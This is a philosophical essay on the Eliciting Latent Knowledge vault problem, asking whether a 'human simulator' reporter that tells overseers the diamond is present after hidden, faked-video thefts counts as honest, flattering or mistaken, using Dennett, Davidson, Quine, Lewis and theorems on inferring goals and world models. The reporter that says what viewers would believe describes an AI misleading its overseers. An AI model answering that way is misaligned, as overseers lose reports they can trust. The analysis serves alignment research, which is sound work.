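This does not make a reporter's honesty indeterminate in the original vault, at least if the question is whether its answers track the diamond's presence. When "it answers truthfully" and "it says what a human would" make different predictions about the human simulator, the second is always correct. These cases also follow an obvious pattern, since they are all hidden thefts. Someone who had bet on truthfulness could use that pattern to improve their predictions, whereas Jones can learn nothing from his losses to Brown.

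A reporter that mixes the two behaviors could be indeterminate in Dennett's sense. Suppose that on the 40 hidden thefts, a reporter answers "No" 20 times and "Yes" 20 times, in no pattern that can be described briefly. Each rule then has 20 exceptions, which take about 138 bits to list. Even with its exceptions included, each rule is far shorter than the full list of answers. Each also predicts 98% of the answers, so neither has an advantage unless it is shorter to state. Dennett would let us choose between them on practical grounds. A trained reporter could easily be such a mixture, since nothing guarantees that training produces one of the two pure cases.

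Before the first hidden theft, the human simulator and the direct translator have given all the same answers, so someone who has seen only 200 training cases can't tell which reporter is which. If the pattern includes answers that the reporter would give, this is ignorance rather than indeterminacy. Dennett's text supports including them. He treats each picture as a window on "an indefinitely larger world of further data", and he thinks of talk about beliefs as an indirect measurement of behavioral dispositions. Bennett agrees with Dennett that when no evidence settles whether an animal believes one thing or another, neither attribution is secretly the right one. But Bennett counts what the animal would do in possible environments as evidence, and evidence of that kind can also distinguish the reporters before any theft.

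If only actual answers counted, whether there was ever a fact about which reporter was truthful would depend on when the owners closed the vault, which is an odd result. Counting dispositions avoids it, but relies on cases that nobody has observed. Dispositions also don't help the owners predict which reporter their training will produce. If the two reporters would give the same answers in every possible case, dispositions can't distinguish them.

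### Is the difference only a convenience?

Many critics have suspected that beliefs, as Dennett describes them, are not real. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a critique first written in the early 1980s, charges him with instrumentalism, the view that a theory is only a tool for making predictions and that its terms need not refer to anything real. Stich had good evidence for the charge, because Dennett had called beliefs and desires "idealized fictions" that help us predict and explain action, and had denied that a system must contain anything corresponding to them.

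Stich illustrates this with two robots from Dennett, both copies of a woman called Mary. Ruth has the same internal workings as Mary, while Sally has a quite different program that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. Mary, Ruth and Sally are indistinguishable from the intentional stance, so we have to attribute the same beliefs to all three. Two reporters in a total match would be in the same position as Ruth and Sally.

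Dennett responds to an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If Martians were so good at physics that they could predict everything we do, particle by particle, without ever treating us as believers, then we might be believers only for observers who can't do the physics. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something objective. They could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares, but they would not see that countless other movements, by other brokers, would have had the same effect on the market. *Real Patterns* adds that people who use beliefs and desires to predict others do well, while nobody has got rich by betting on astrology. Dennett declines to call himself an instrumentalist or a realist, since he thinks his view is clearer than either label.

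This is a good answer to the charge that beliefs are mere fictions, since the owners will lose their diamond in the 40 hidden thefts whichever stance they take. It works less well against another of Stich's arguments. In an earlier reply to Stich, Dennett had conceded that discovering some "people" were puppets remotely controlled by Martians would upset our view of them as believers and moral agents. Stich points out that the puppets would be as predictable as before. If the discovery should still change our minds, then the kind of belief that matters to us morally involves more than predictable behavior. Honesty seems similar in this respect, and someone who calls the human simulator dishonest may be objecting to how it arrives at its answers as well as to the answers.

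Stich also objects to the assumption of rationality. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives us the wrong change, we assume he is bad at sums, not that he has strange beliefs about quarters. Stich thinks we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves, including our usual mistakes, not with a perfect reasoner. The human simulator supports his view. To predict it, we have to know which films would fool an ordinary viewer, and a theory of what a perfectly rational viewer ought to believe would sometimes give the wrong answer.

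McCarthy would not expect a verdict on every case. In his comments on Dennett, he argues that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories. If we push them beyond the cases those theories cover, we have to improvise, and some concepts may not extend at all. They still have meaning where they normally apply. In his longer paper, he gives the example of two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. One blames the pupil's stiff knees and the other the way he placed his weight. After watching a film, they agree that it was the knees. They can settle this because they share a theory of skiing, although neither could say exactly what the world would have been like if the pupil had bent his knees.

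Our everyday theory of honesty is about speakers who have opinions and either share or hide them. In the same paper, McCarthy proposes counting a machine's assertions among its beliefs unless we also attribute to it a goal that involves lying. The direct translator fits this proposal easily because its answers agree with what the rest of the system predicts, but the human simulator doesn't fit it after a hidden theft. If we count the simulator's "Yes" as a belief about the diamond, it contradicts the system's own predictions, and if we call it a lie, we have to attribute a goal that explains nothing else. The remaining option is to take the "Yes" as a sincere answer about something other than the diamond.

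## Does charity make the human simulator honest about something else?

We need to know what the human simulator's words mean to tell whether its "Yes" could be a sincere answer about something other than the diamond. Davidson's theory is the most useful here because his interpreter starts without knowing what any of a speaker's words mean.

### How Davidson's interpreter works

Davidson set out his method in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), a year before Lewis used the same title. His interpreter can observe which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. This assumes little, since we can often tell that people accept a sentence even when we don't understand it ourselves.

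Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* quotes his description of this as a "vector of two forces". Suppose a man calls out "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. The word may be about rabbits, and he has seen one, or it may be about foxes, and he has mistaken the rabbit for a fox. If the interpreter knew either what he meant or what he believed, she could work out the other, but she knows neither. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* quotes his solution, "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied". Charity is that method. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true while she works out what his words mean.

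The interpreter notes that on Saturday at noon a speaker held "Gavagai!" true and a rabbit was in view. After many such cases, she generalizes that speakers of this language hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. She then applies charity by assuming that they are right about such things, and concludes that "Gavagai!" *is* true when, and only when, the speaker can see a rabbit.

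Her conclusion has a form that Davidson took from the logician Alfred Tarski, as in "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". Davidson wanted a finite set of rules about words that would produce one such statement for every sentence in the language, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains. The interpreter keeps adjusting the meanings and beliefs until the whole theory fits what the speaker does.

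Now pretend that we do not know that the reporter answers in English. We see it accept the sentence "The diamond is in the room" in some situations and reject it in others, and we assume that its "Yes" shows that it holds the sentence true. Here are two candidates for the meaning:

"The diamond is in the room" is true if and only if the diamond is in the room.

"The diamond is in the room" is true if and only if a person who watched the predicted video would conclude that the diamond is in the room.

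In the simplified vault of 1,000 cases, the two candidates agree on the 960 cases that viewers judge correctly. Davidson faced a similar difficulty. Snow is white and grass is green, so "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is also true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had two replies. A theory that links "Schnee" to grass will go wrong elsewhere, for example when people point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee!" And his statements about truth are meant as laws, which must also hold in circumstances that never arise. So we should consider hidden thefts even if none has happened, and ask the reporter about more than one sentence.

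Unlike the developers, this interpreter can know about every theft. In *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), Abram Demski applies radical interpretation to the vault problem. He points out that the interpreter would have the physical facts if they were needed, while developers cannot train a reporter on them.

### Truth or intelligibility

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity as a rival to charity. On this principle, we should attribute to speakers the beliefs and desires that we would have in their circumstances. According to a philosophy page from Lander University, interpreters who follow charity try to maximize truth, while those who follow humanity try to maximize intelligibility.

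Suppose a visitor watches the faked video and says "The diamond is there." If we want as many of her statements as possible to be true, we have a reason to interpret her as talking about the picture. The principle of humanity gives us no such reason, because her mistake is understandable. We would have believed the same falsehood in her position.

In practice Davidson is closer to the principle of humanity than his talk of maximizing agreement suggests. His interpreter asks what she would believe in the speaker's position, and attributes a false belief if what she knows about the speaker makes that more reasonable.

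The human simulator's position is harder to identify. It ignores everything in the predictor's state except the video, like someone who has a complete police file but looks only at the photograph on the cover. If we imagine ourselves with the file, we would believe that the diamond is gone, but if we imagine having seen only the photograph, we would believe that it is there. The principle of humanity does not determine which of these situations we should imagine.

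### Three readings of one "Yes"

A thief has taken the diamond and faked the video perfectly, and the system with the human simulator says that the diamond is in the room. On the *error reading*, the sentence has its English meaning, and the system sincerely believes it but is wrong. On the *flattery reading*, the sentence has its English meaning, but the system knows the diamond is gone and says what its audience thinks. On the *viewer reading*, the sentence means that a person who watched the video would think the diamond was there, so the system is sincere and right.

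The flattery is of an odd kind, because the simulator agrees with viewers even when they can see that the diamond is gone.

| Reading | Truth, over 1,000 cases | Rationality | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 40 false statements and 40 false beliefs | The system predicts an empty pedestal behind the screen but believes the diamond is on it | English meanings, no special goal |
| Flattery | 40 false statements, no false beliefs | Beliefs fit predictions, given a goal of agreeing with viewers | English meanings, one special goal |
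| Viewer | No false statements or beliefs | Beliefs fit predictions | Unusual meanings, no special goal |

The error reading looks bad if the speaker is the whole system, including the predictor, but much better if the speaker is the reporter alone, because the reporter makes no predictions that could conflict with its answers.

Davidson's method creates a problem for the flattery reading. His interpreter can decide that a speaker is sometimes insincere only after she has interpreted many sincere statements. If the simulator says everything to agree with viewers, even its 960 correct answers don't show what it holds true, so she has no sincere statements to start from.

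So the viewer reading does best on truth and at least as well as the others on rationality. Quine's maxim for translators, quoted on the Lander University page, also supports it. Quine thought that when someone says something startlingly false, the likely explanation is a hidden difference of language. A speaker who says that the diamond is in the room but predicts an empty pedestal may well be using the words differently than we do.

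Charity favors the English meaning for the direct translator's answers, which makes them all true. If we stopped here, both reporters would count as honest but speaking different languages that happen to sound the same. The owners would still lose their diamond, but because they misunderstood the human simulator, not because it lied.

A less strict theory could avoid choosing one meaning. Demski considers the idea that a belief means an event to the extent that it tracks whether the event happens. The simulator says "Yes" in 940 cases. The viewer would agree in all of them, and the diamond is there in 900 (about 96%). Its "Yes" would then be fully about the viewer and almost as much about the diamond. Demski concedes that we don't usually talk about meaning this way, because it gives each statement a cloud of probabilities instead of a specific meaning.

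### A question that the viewer reading gets wrong

Suppose we ask the simulator, "Could the diamond be gone even though everyone who watched the video would think it was there?" A sensible person would say "Yes", because people know that someone can fake a video. The simulator therefore says "Yes" too.

On the viewer reading, "the diamond is gone" means viewers would conclude that it is gone. The question then becomes whether viewers could conclude that the diamond is gone even though they would all conclude that it is there. Unless the viewers contradict themselves, the true answer is "No". The simulator's answer, "Yes", is therefore false on the reading that was supposed to make the simulator truthful.

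There are other questions like this. Suppose the video shows a thief with his hands in his pockets, and we ask, "Is he either left-handed or not left-handed?" A person would say "Yes", and so does the simulator. But on the viewer reading, the question is whether viewers would conclude that he is left-handed or conclude that he isn't. They would conclude neither, since they can't see his hands, so the correct answer on that reading is "No".

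We can repair the reading by moving the viewer to the front. Leave every sentence in ordinary English and put "According to the simulated human" before the whole of it. Writing H[…] for "according to the simulated human, …", we can compare the two versions of the question about the diamond:

Viewer reading: it could be that H[the diamond is gone] and H[the diamond is there].

Prefix reading: H[it could be that the diamond is gone and every viewer thinks it is there].

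The viewer reading describes something impossible, but the prefix reading is true because the simulated human does think it could happen. We similarly leave out "according to the stories" when we say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street.

The repair works for every question. The simulator answers "Yes" to a sentence exactly when the simulated human would accept it, and on the prefix reading, the "Yes" is true in exactly those cases. Similarly, its "No" is true whenever the simulated human would reject the sentence.

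No answer from the simulator can count against the prefix reading, because that reading makes every answer true. Suppose we ask it, "When you say the diamond is there, do you only mean that a viewer would think so?" A person would reply, "No, I mean that it's there", so the simulator also says "No". With the prefix added, this apparent denial of the prefix reading is a true report of what a person would say. If we ask the simulator whether it is a human being, its "Yes" is also true on this reading.

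### True interpretations are cheap

A post on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work, suggests that we should not be impressed when an interpretation makes every answer true. It treats the reporter as a dictionary that links human words to parts of the predictor's network. Training may not produce an honest dictionary, one that calls a sentence true only if it is true of the things its words refer to, because the only feedback comes from a human teacher and many dictionaries make the teacher's answers true.

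Suppose the teacher says that the diamond is in the room and the thief is not. We can pick any two numbers stored in the network, let "the diamond" refer to the first and "the thief" to the second, and let "in the room" apply only to the first. Both of the teacher's claims are then true. If the teacher had said the opposite, we could have made that true by letting "in the room" apply only to the second number. We can do all this without checking what the numbers do in the network.

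Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and", "all" and "some", can be interpreted so that every sentence is true, given enough objects for the words to refer to. So a reporter could work out what the teacher would say, construct a dictionary that makes it true, and answer "honestly" according to that dictionary. After a hidden theft, it would be as misleading as the human simulator. To exclude it, we need an account of which interpretation is intended, because truth alone does not determine this.

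Davidson can exclude the crudest of these dictionaries because he requires one finite set of rules for the whole language, which must also hold in situations that never arise. A dictionary that changes the meaning of "in the room" whenever the teacher changes her mind breaks that requirement. (Lewis adds a preference for natural meanings over artificial ones.) The prefix reading meets the requirement, since it applies the same rule to every sentence in every situation.

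A better objection is that the prefix would work equally well for people. Suppose the visitor is a typical viewer. If we put "According to a typical viewer" before everything she says about the vault, all of it comes out true. Then no typical viewer could ever be wrong about the vault, which is absurd. But the simulator gives the same answers she does, because it copies people like her. If answers alone fix meaning, its "Yes" means what hers does, and after a hidden theft both are false. To defend the prefix reading of the simulator, we have to find a difference between it and her other than their answers.

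### Evidence beyond the answers

One difference between the visitor and the whole system with the human simulator is what they predict. If a robot arm pulled down the screen in front of the camera, the visitor would be astonished to see an empty pedestal. Her surprise would show that she believed the diamond was there, which counts against adding a prefix to her words. The whole system predicts the empty pedestal, which counts against the error reading but not against the flattery or prefix readings. If we interpret the reporter alone, we have no such reason to treat its words differently from the visitor's.

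An interpreter who could look inside might find another difference. The Alignment Research Center notes that the human simulator performs inference in the human's model, which suggests that it contains a description of that model. This description would be the "simulated human" in the prefix. The visitor doesn't need a separate model of a viewer because she reasons as one. But Davidson's interpreter works from speech, behavior and surroundings, so the interpreter would not discover this difference. Discovering it would not rule out flattery either, since a flatterer also needs to know what the audience thinks.

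Davidson's *Externalisms* raises the possibility that all three readings are too generous. A child who says "That's a table" whenever adults would may only have a habit that matches theirs. Davidson argues that to have mastered the word, the child must also understand that the statement could be wrong. He distinguishes "following the crowd" from being right, and he thinks the difference shows in behavior. People who grasp it will change their minds because a new view fits their observations better, not just because others disagree.

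After a hidden theft, the direct translator correctly disagrees with every viewer. The human simulator changes its answer when the screen comes down, but only because the viewer it simulates would. It never disagrees with that viewer, so it is a nearly pure case of following the crowd.

Davidson might conclude that the simulator means nothing by its answers. He says that a creature or machine can sort shapes and colors much as we do without making any judgments, and that thought requires communication with others who respond to the same things. This seems too strict for a system that answers all sorts of questions in fluent English, including questions about its own mistakes. Davidson also admits that he cannot explain, without using mental terms, how grasping a concept differs from following a routine. His test gives us a reason to doubt that the simulator understands its answers, but doesn't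 let us settle whether it does.

### The diamond or the picture

We can also ask what the reporter's words are connected to in the world. Davidson and Quine disagreed about which connections matter. When someone sees a rabbit, light from the rabbit reaches the eyes, nerves fire, and a belief forms. Quine's early theory starts from the nerves. *Between the Proximal and the Distal* (Vilardo, 2025) describes his view as holding that words have meaning only as their use in sentences is conditioned to sensory stimuli. The "stimulus meaning" of a simple observation sentence consists of the stimulations that lead a person to accept or reject it. Davidson called this a proximal theory because it uses the near end of the causal chain. His own distal theory starts from the rabbit.

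Davidson argues for the distant cause by what he calls triangulation. Two people look at a cow, and each notices how the other responds to it. The cow causes both responses, although different light reaches each person's eyes and different nerves fire. Davidson takes the content of what they say to come from this common cause. He also thinks the proximal theory leads to skepticism. As Greimann (2005) explains the argument, if stimulation fixed meaning completely, an interpreter could understand a speaker correctly and still find the speaker massively mistaken about the world.

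On Quine's theory, "The diamond is in the room" is about the diamond, not the video. Bergström explains in *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism* that stimulation may fix what a sentence means without being what the sentence is about, and that Quine insisted his observation sentences are as much about the outside world as Davidson's. In one of Bergström's examples, somebody manipulates your nerve endings by remote control so that it seems to be raining. You say "It's raining" and mean what you always mean by it. Your belief is justified but false. Someone watching a faked video of the vault is in much the same position when they say the diamond is in the room.

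Stimulations are private and can't show directly that two people mean the same thing, so Bergström suggests that they mean the same by an observation sentence if they are disposed to accept and reject it on the same occasions. By this test, the human simulator means what a human viewer means by "The diamond is in the room", because it accepts the sentence in the same 940 cases. The direct translator accepts it in only 900. After a hidden theft, the viewer's "Yes" is a false statement about the diamond, so the simulator's "Yes" is too. If we interpret the reporter alone, this supports the error reading.

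Davidson's distal theory also seems to favor the diamond, but this is less clear for the vault than for a cow. The predictor and the people who label the training cases share the footage as well as the diamond, and a picture on a screen is as public as a cow. Bergström proposes that Davidson's distant cause should be the nearest event in the causal chain that is both publicly observable and salient to the people involved. The picture is the nearest public event, but the diamond stands out to people. It is not obvious what stands out to a reporter that has encountered diamonds only through footage.

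Davidson denies that a teacher's meaning passes automatically to the learner, so the reporter's sentence need not be about diamonds just because the labelers were talking about diamonds. The learner's word gets its meaning from the examples in the lessons. If the teacher mistakes fake cows for real ones, the learner's word applies to the fakes from the start. Similarly, if the training data include a few undetected thefts labeled "Yes", the reporter's sentence may apply to a convincing picture with no diamond behind it. Labeling errors would then affect what the reporter means as well as which reporter gets the lower loss. And if every label is correct, each "Yes" in training went with both a diamond and a picture of one, so we can't tell from the lessons which of the two the reporter learned to talk about.

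Things could also change after training. Bergström imagines a man who learned the word "red" in the usual way and then, perhaps because of strange spectacles, starts to say "That's red" only when he looks at green things. On the distal theory, his word now seems to mean green. On the proximal theory, if the stimulations are the same as before, he still means red and is now systematically mistaken. Bergström finds the proximal verdict more plausible, though he doubts there is any fact of the matter.

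Suppose a stronger AI takes over the vault, and 900 of the next 1,000 cases are hidden thefts, while the diamond is untouched in the other 100. The human simulator says "Yes" every time. On the English meaning, 900 of those answers are false, so an interpreter trying to maximize truth has a strong reason to choose another meaning. The meaning of the simulator's answers would then depend on how often thefts succeed. Davidson can avoid this odd result by letting the original lessons fix the meaning, but then he has to accept that the simulator is usually wrong.

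Davidson argues that most of our beliefs must be true because an interpreter who knew everything and followed his method would attribute mostly true beliefs to us. *Causation, Interpretation and Omniscience* finds a related conflict, arguing that the assumptions behind this argument are incompatible with his view that the object of a belief is its cause. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* goes further, arguing that the radical interpreter's data are too limited for her to reach her goal.

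For the whole system, the evidence from predictions is stronger than the evidence from training, and it leaves two readings. The system's "Yes" is flattery if its words have their English meanings, but honest if they carry a silent prefix. The choice between them depends partly on whether the system has a goal of agreeing with viewers, and we cannot determine this from its answers, which would be the same on either reading.

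## How much of a system's beliefs and goals does its behavior fix?

Whether the human simulator has a goal of agreeing with viewers is one case of the general problem of inferring a system's beliefs and goals from its choices. Several theorems address this problem, assuming we know everything the system would choose. Some show that we can infer almost nothing about its beliefs and goals, while others show that we can recover a detailed model of its surroundings. The theorems can all be true because they make different assumptions.

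### Trading belief against value

Suppose a reporter gives whichever answer has the higher expected value. Write p for its credence (its degree of belief) that the diamond is in the room, a for the value it places on a correct "Yes", and b for the value it places on a correct "No". Wrong answers are worth nothing. The reporter says "Yes" when

p × a > (1 − p) × b.

Reporter A has a credence of 0.1 and values a correct "Yes" at 9 and a correct "No" at 1. Both sides of the formula equal 0.9, so A is indifferent between the two answers. Reporter B is also indifferent, because it has a credence of 0.5 and values both correct answers equally.

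A and B still give the same answer when they get more evidence. Suppose the camera shows something that is three times as likely if the diamond is there. Each reporter should multiply its odds by three, which takes A's credence to 0.25 and B's to 0.75. For A, the expected value of "Yes" is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 and that of "No" is 0.75. For B, the values are 0.75 and 0.25. Both say "Yes", which has three times the expected value of "No" for each of them.

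Asking for a probability does not distinguish A from B either. Suppose the penalty for stating a probability q that the diamond is there is (1 − q)² if it is there and q² if it is gone, and A cares nine times as much about the first penalty. A's expected loss is 0.1 × 9 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × 1 × q². Both squared terms have a weight of 0.9, so A does best by stating 0.5, as B does.

The same method works for any number of choices. If we multiply the probability of each possible state of the world by some positive number, divide the value of every outcome in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add to one, the ranking of the options does not change. Preferences fix a single set of probabilities only if we assume that an outcome has the same value in every state. Under that assumption, the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences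 obey certain rules of consistency chooses as if maximizing expected value for exactly one set of probabilities. But money, for example, may be worth more or less to someone who is ill, and if we allow for this, many sets of probabilities fit the same preferences.

*Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that descriptions can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. That seems right for A and B, since A thinks the diamond is probably gone and B has no idea. So they don't seem to be two notations for one state of mind, the way Fahrenheit and Celsius are two scales for temperature.

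An interpretationist can separate them using charity. We tell both reporters there is a 30% probability that a machine has left the diamond in the room. If they believe us, A compares 2.7 with 0.7 and says "Yes", while B compares 0.3 with 0.7 and says "No". To maintain that A values both answers equally, we would have to say that A heard "30%" and came to believe about 79%. By the principle of charity, we should prefer the simpler interpretation, in which A believes what we said and cares more about one of the answers.

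### Any goal fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a broader result about goals. They assume the observer has perfect knowledge of the environment and of the agent's policy, the rule for what it does in every state. They model the agent as a reward function, which scores each action in each state from −1 to 1, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases.

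For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the policy. Watching the agent for longer can't help, since this holds even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Whatever an assistant does to serve the agent, it will fall short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall under some reward function that fits the agent's behavior.

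Here are five accounts of the human simulator, all of which predict its answers in all 1,000 cases:

| Goal | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Agree with viewers | Picks the best answer |
| Disagree with viewers | Picks the worst answer |
| Tell the truth about the diamond | Picks the best answer it can, but hidden tampering fools it |
| Give exactly the answers it gives | Picks the best answer |
| None | Gives these answers regardless |

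Preferring the simplest account doesn't tell us which goal a system has. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two rows add only a few lines to the policy, so they are about as simple as an account can be. The second row is the first with two minus signs added, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Dennett's bit count doesn't help either, because it measures how briefly we can describe the answers, and all five accounts describe the same answers.

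Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which steps such as "pick the largest" take little code. They also argue, without a proof, that a sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the silly ones, because it would have to give the exact size of every bias and people disagree about what counts as irrational. That argument doesn't apply to the human simulator. Its policy is to say what a viewer would, so "agree with viewers" is hardly longer than the policy, and the sensible account is about as complex as the silly ones.

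Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want.

Interpretationists have always made such assumptions. Dennett begins by assuming that the system is rational, which rules out interpreting it as always picking what it wants least. The desire to give exactly the answers one gives is chosen to fit the behavior, like the lectern's desire to stay where it is. The last row attributes no goal at all. The remaining goals are agreement and truth, and rationality doesn't clearly favor either if we interpret the reporter alone. The theorem therefore makes interpretationism depend heavily on its norms, but doesn't refute it.

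### Recovering a world model from choices

We can learn much more from behavior if we already know the goal. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does well under enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. A causal model covers which things usually occur together and what would happen if someone intervened. For example, a causal model of the weather would include both that a barometer falls before a storm and that pushing the needle down won't bring rain.

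Their agent makes a single decision that does not affect its environment, as a reporter does when it answers a question. We know its utility function, which gives the value of each decision in each situation. The best decision must depend on how the environment works. We tell the agent about every change we make to the environment, and it must do well after all changes of a certain kind, such as fixing a variable at some value or choosing at random between two such changes. For almost all tasks like this, the agent's optimal choices determine the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that influences its success. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, we get an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links.

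Suppose we want to know how likely the diamond is to survive the night with the alarm off. The agent gets one point for a correct answer about the diamond and nothing for a wrong one. We tell it that with probability q we will switch off the alarm and leave the vault alone, and that otherwise we will remove the diamond ourselves. If r is the chance that the diamond survives with the alarm off, the diamond will still be in the vault with probability q × r. A good agent therefore changes its answer from "No" to "Yes" when q × r passes one half. If we raise q slowly and the answer changes when q is 0.625, then r = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. We then repeat the test with the alarm forced on. If r is different, the alarm affects whether the diamond survives. Richens and Everitt show how to do this for every relevant variable.

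The calculation depends on knowing the utility function. An agent that valued a correct "Yes" nine times as much as a correct "No" would also change its answer at 0.625 if r were only 0.16. So the trade-off between belief and value remains, and the theorem avoids it by taking the values as given.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for agents that act over many steps. They assume an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that can see which state it is in. The agent pursues goals made up of at most n sub-goals. They also assume that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it may fall short.

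Suppose a lock in the vault catches on 70% of attempts. We let the agent choose between two goals: to try the lock ten times and have it catch at most r times, or to try it ten times and have it catch more than r times. When r is 6, the second goal is likelier to succeed (65%), but when r is 7, the first is (62%). A good agent therefore switches goals at seven, and seven out of ten gives us the 70%. In general, if P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in the estimate is at most

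√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the lock, with n = 101 and a perfect agent, the bound is about 0.065. It rises to about 0.092 if the agent succeeds only half as often as it could. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered models had a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

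However, the method recovers nothing from an agent that is only good at achieving goals in the very next step. For such agents, Richens and colleagues prove that no method could recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities. A reporter that answers one question at a time is much like this, so the 2025 theorem is more useful for the part of the system that predicts and plans. (The 2024 theorem can handle single answers because it varies the environment instead of the goal.)

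### What if the agent sees only the video?

The vault's AI can't see everything that happens in the vault. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and may choose at random. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states. The agent has to know the odds to choose the likelier goal, even if it can never tell whether it has succeeded.

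Cifuentes notes that this changes if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. An optimal agent then doesn't need to know the underlying world. The vault's AI is in this position when people rate its plans by how the video looks. Good ratings therefore don't guarantee that it has a model of the diamond, except to the extent that the diamond affects the video.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi 2026) shows what an agent must keep track of to predict its observations well. Suppose two histories end with the same picture of a diamond on its pedestal, but in one of them a thief has taken the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera. We ask the system to bet on whether the camera will show an empty pedestal after a robot arm pulls down any screen in front of it. The right bets for the two histories are opposite, and each wins 90% of the time. A system that kept no record of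 the difference would bet the same way both times and win only half its bets on average. So a system that wins nearly 90% of them must carry information about the tampering. At least for an interpretationist, this is a good reason to say that the system literally knows about the theft.

The bets have to be about something that depends on the tampering because, as Nayebi remarks, no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states that its goals never test. Simple bets also don't show how confident a system is, since one that is 60% sure the pedestal is empty and one that is 95% sure will both bet on it. To tell them apart, we can offer each system a choice between that bet and a lottery with known odds, and vary the odds until it switches.

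### From the predictor to the reporter's answers

Richens and colleagues relate an agent's environment, goal and policy. Planning finds the policy from the environment and the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the environment and the policy. The world-model theorems recover the environment from the goal and the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that inverse reinforcement learning fails if we don't know how rational the agent is, but this is no objection to the world-model theorems.

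We can score the whole system's predictions by comparing them with the footage. If it also predicts well when the robot arm moves or the alarm goes off, this supports attributing to it a model of the vault in which the diamond is gone. Richens and colleagues show that an agent's policy encodes a model, but they make no claim about whether the agent plans with it or what the agent knows. An interpretationist can go further and attribute beliefs about the diamond to the system if those beliefs best explain its predictions and plans.

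But the predictor's success doesn't distinguish the two reporters, because they share a predictor. If we replaced the reporter with a coin flip, with heads meaning "Yes", the predictions would be just as good and we could still attribute the same model of the vault, but the answers would no longer express anything. So the predictor's success can't show that a reporter's answers express the predictor's model.

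To apply the theorems to the answers, we have to decide what makes an answer good. If a good answer is a true one about the diamond, the direct translator does well under every change to the vault for which the predictor is right. The human simulator doesn't, because some changes would make hidden thefts common. Richens and Everitt's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the human simulator.

If a good answer is one a viewer would give, the human simulator answers perfectly. If it still does so when we tell it about changes to the diamond and the screen, the theorem implies that its answers encode how these affect the video. So we could learn a great deal about the diamond from a reporter whose answers only described what viewers think.

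The amount of information in the answers doesn't help us choose between the two standards. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m available actions. For 1,000 states and two actions, that is 1,000 bits. The result holds for any non-constant reward function, so the figure is the same whether the policy is optimal for telling the truth or for agreeing with viewers. To say which the reporter is doing, an interpreter needs either norms about which goals to attribute or facts beyond behavior.

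## Which facts does Lewis allow the interpreter to use?

Lewis gives the interpreter both norms about which attitudes to attribute and facts that go beyond behavior. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis uses P for all the facts about Karl as a physical system. P covers how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, and the same kinds of facts about each of his parts, down to the masses and charges of his particles. It also covers his history and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. Davidson's interpreter has only behavior to go on. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) also emphasizes this difference. For the vault, P would include every number that the predictor and reporter compute, so the interpreter has all the facts about the mechanism from the start.

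The interpreter uses P to work out Karl's beliefs and desires, as expressed in our language and in his, and what his sentences mean. If Karl speaks an unfamiliar language, we might discover that he accepts a certain sentence but still not know what belief it expresses.

Lewis assumes that two Karls exactly alike in P, the physical facts about them, could not differ in their beliefs, desires or meanings. The two reporters run different programs, so they differ in P even if they would give the same answer to every possible question. The assumption therefore allows their contents to differ, but whether they do depends on how the interpreter gets from P to beliefs, desires and meanings.

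### Six constraints

Lewis gives six principles for getting from P to an interpretation. He says they must come from common sense, because a theory built on specialist science would no longer be about what we ordinarily call belief.

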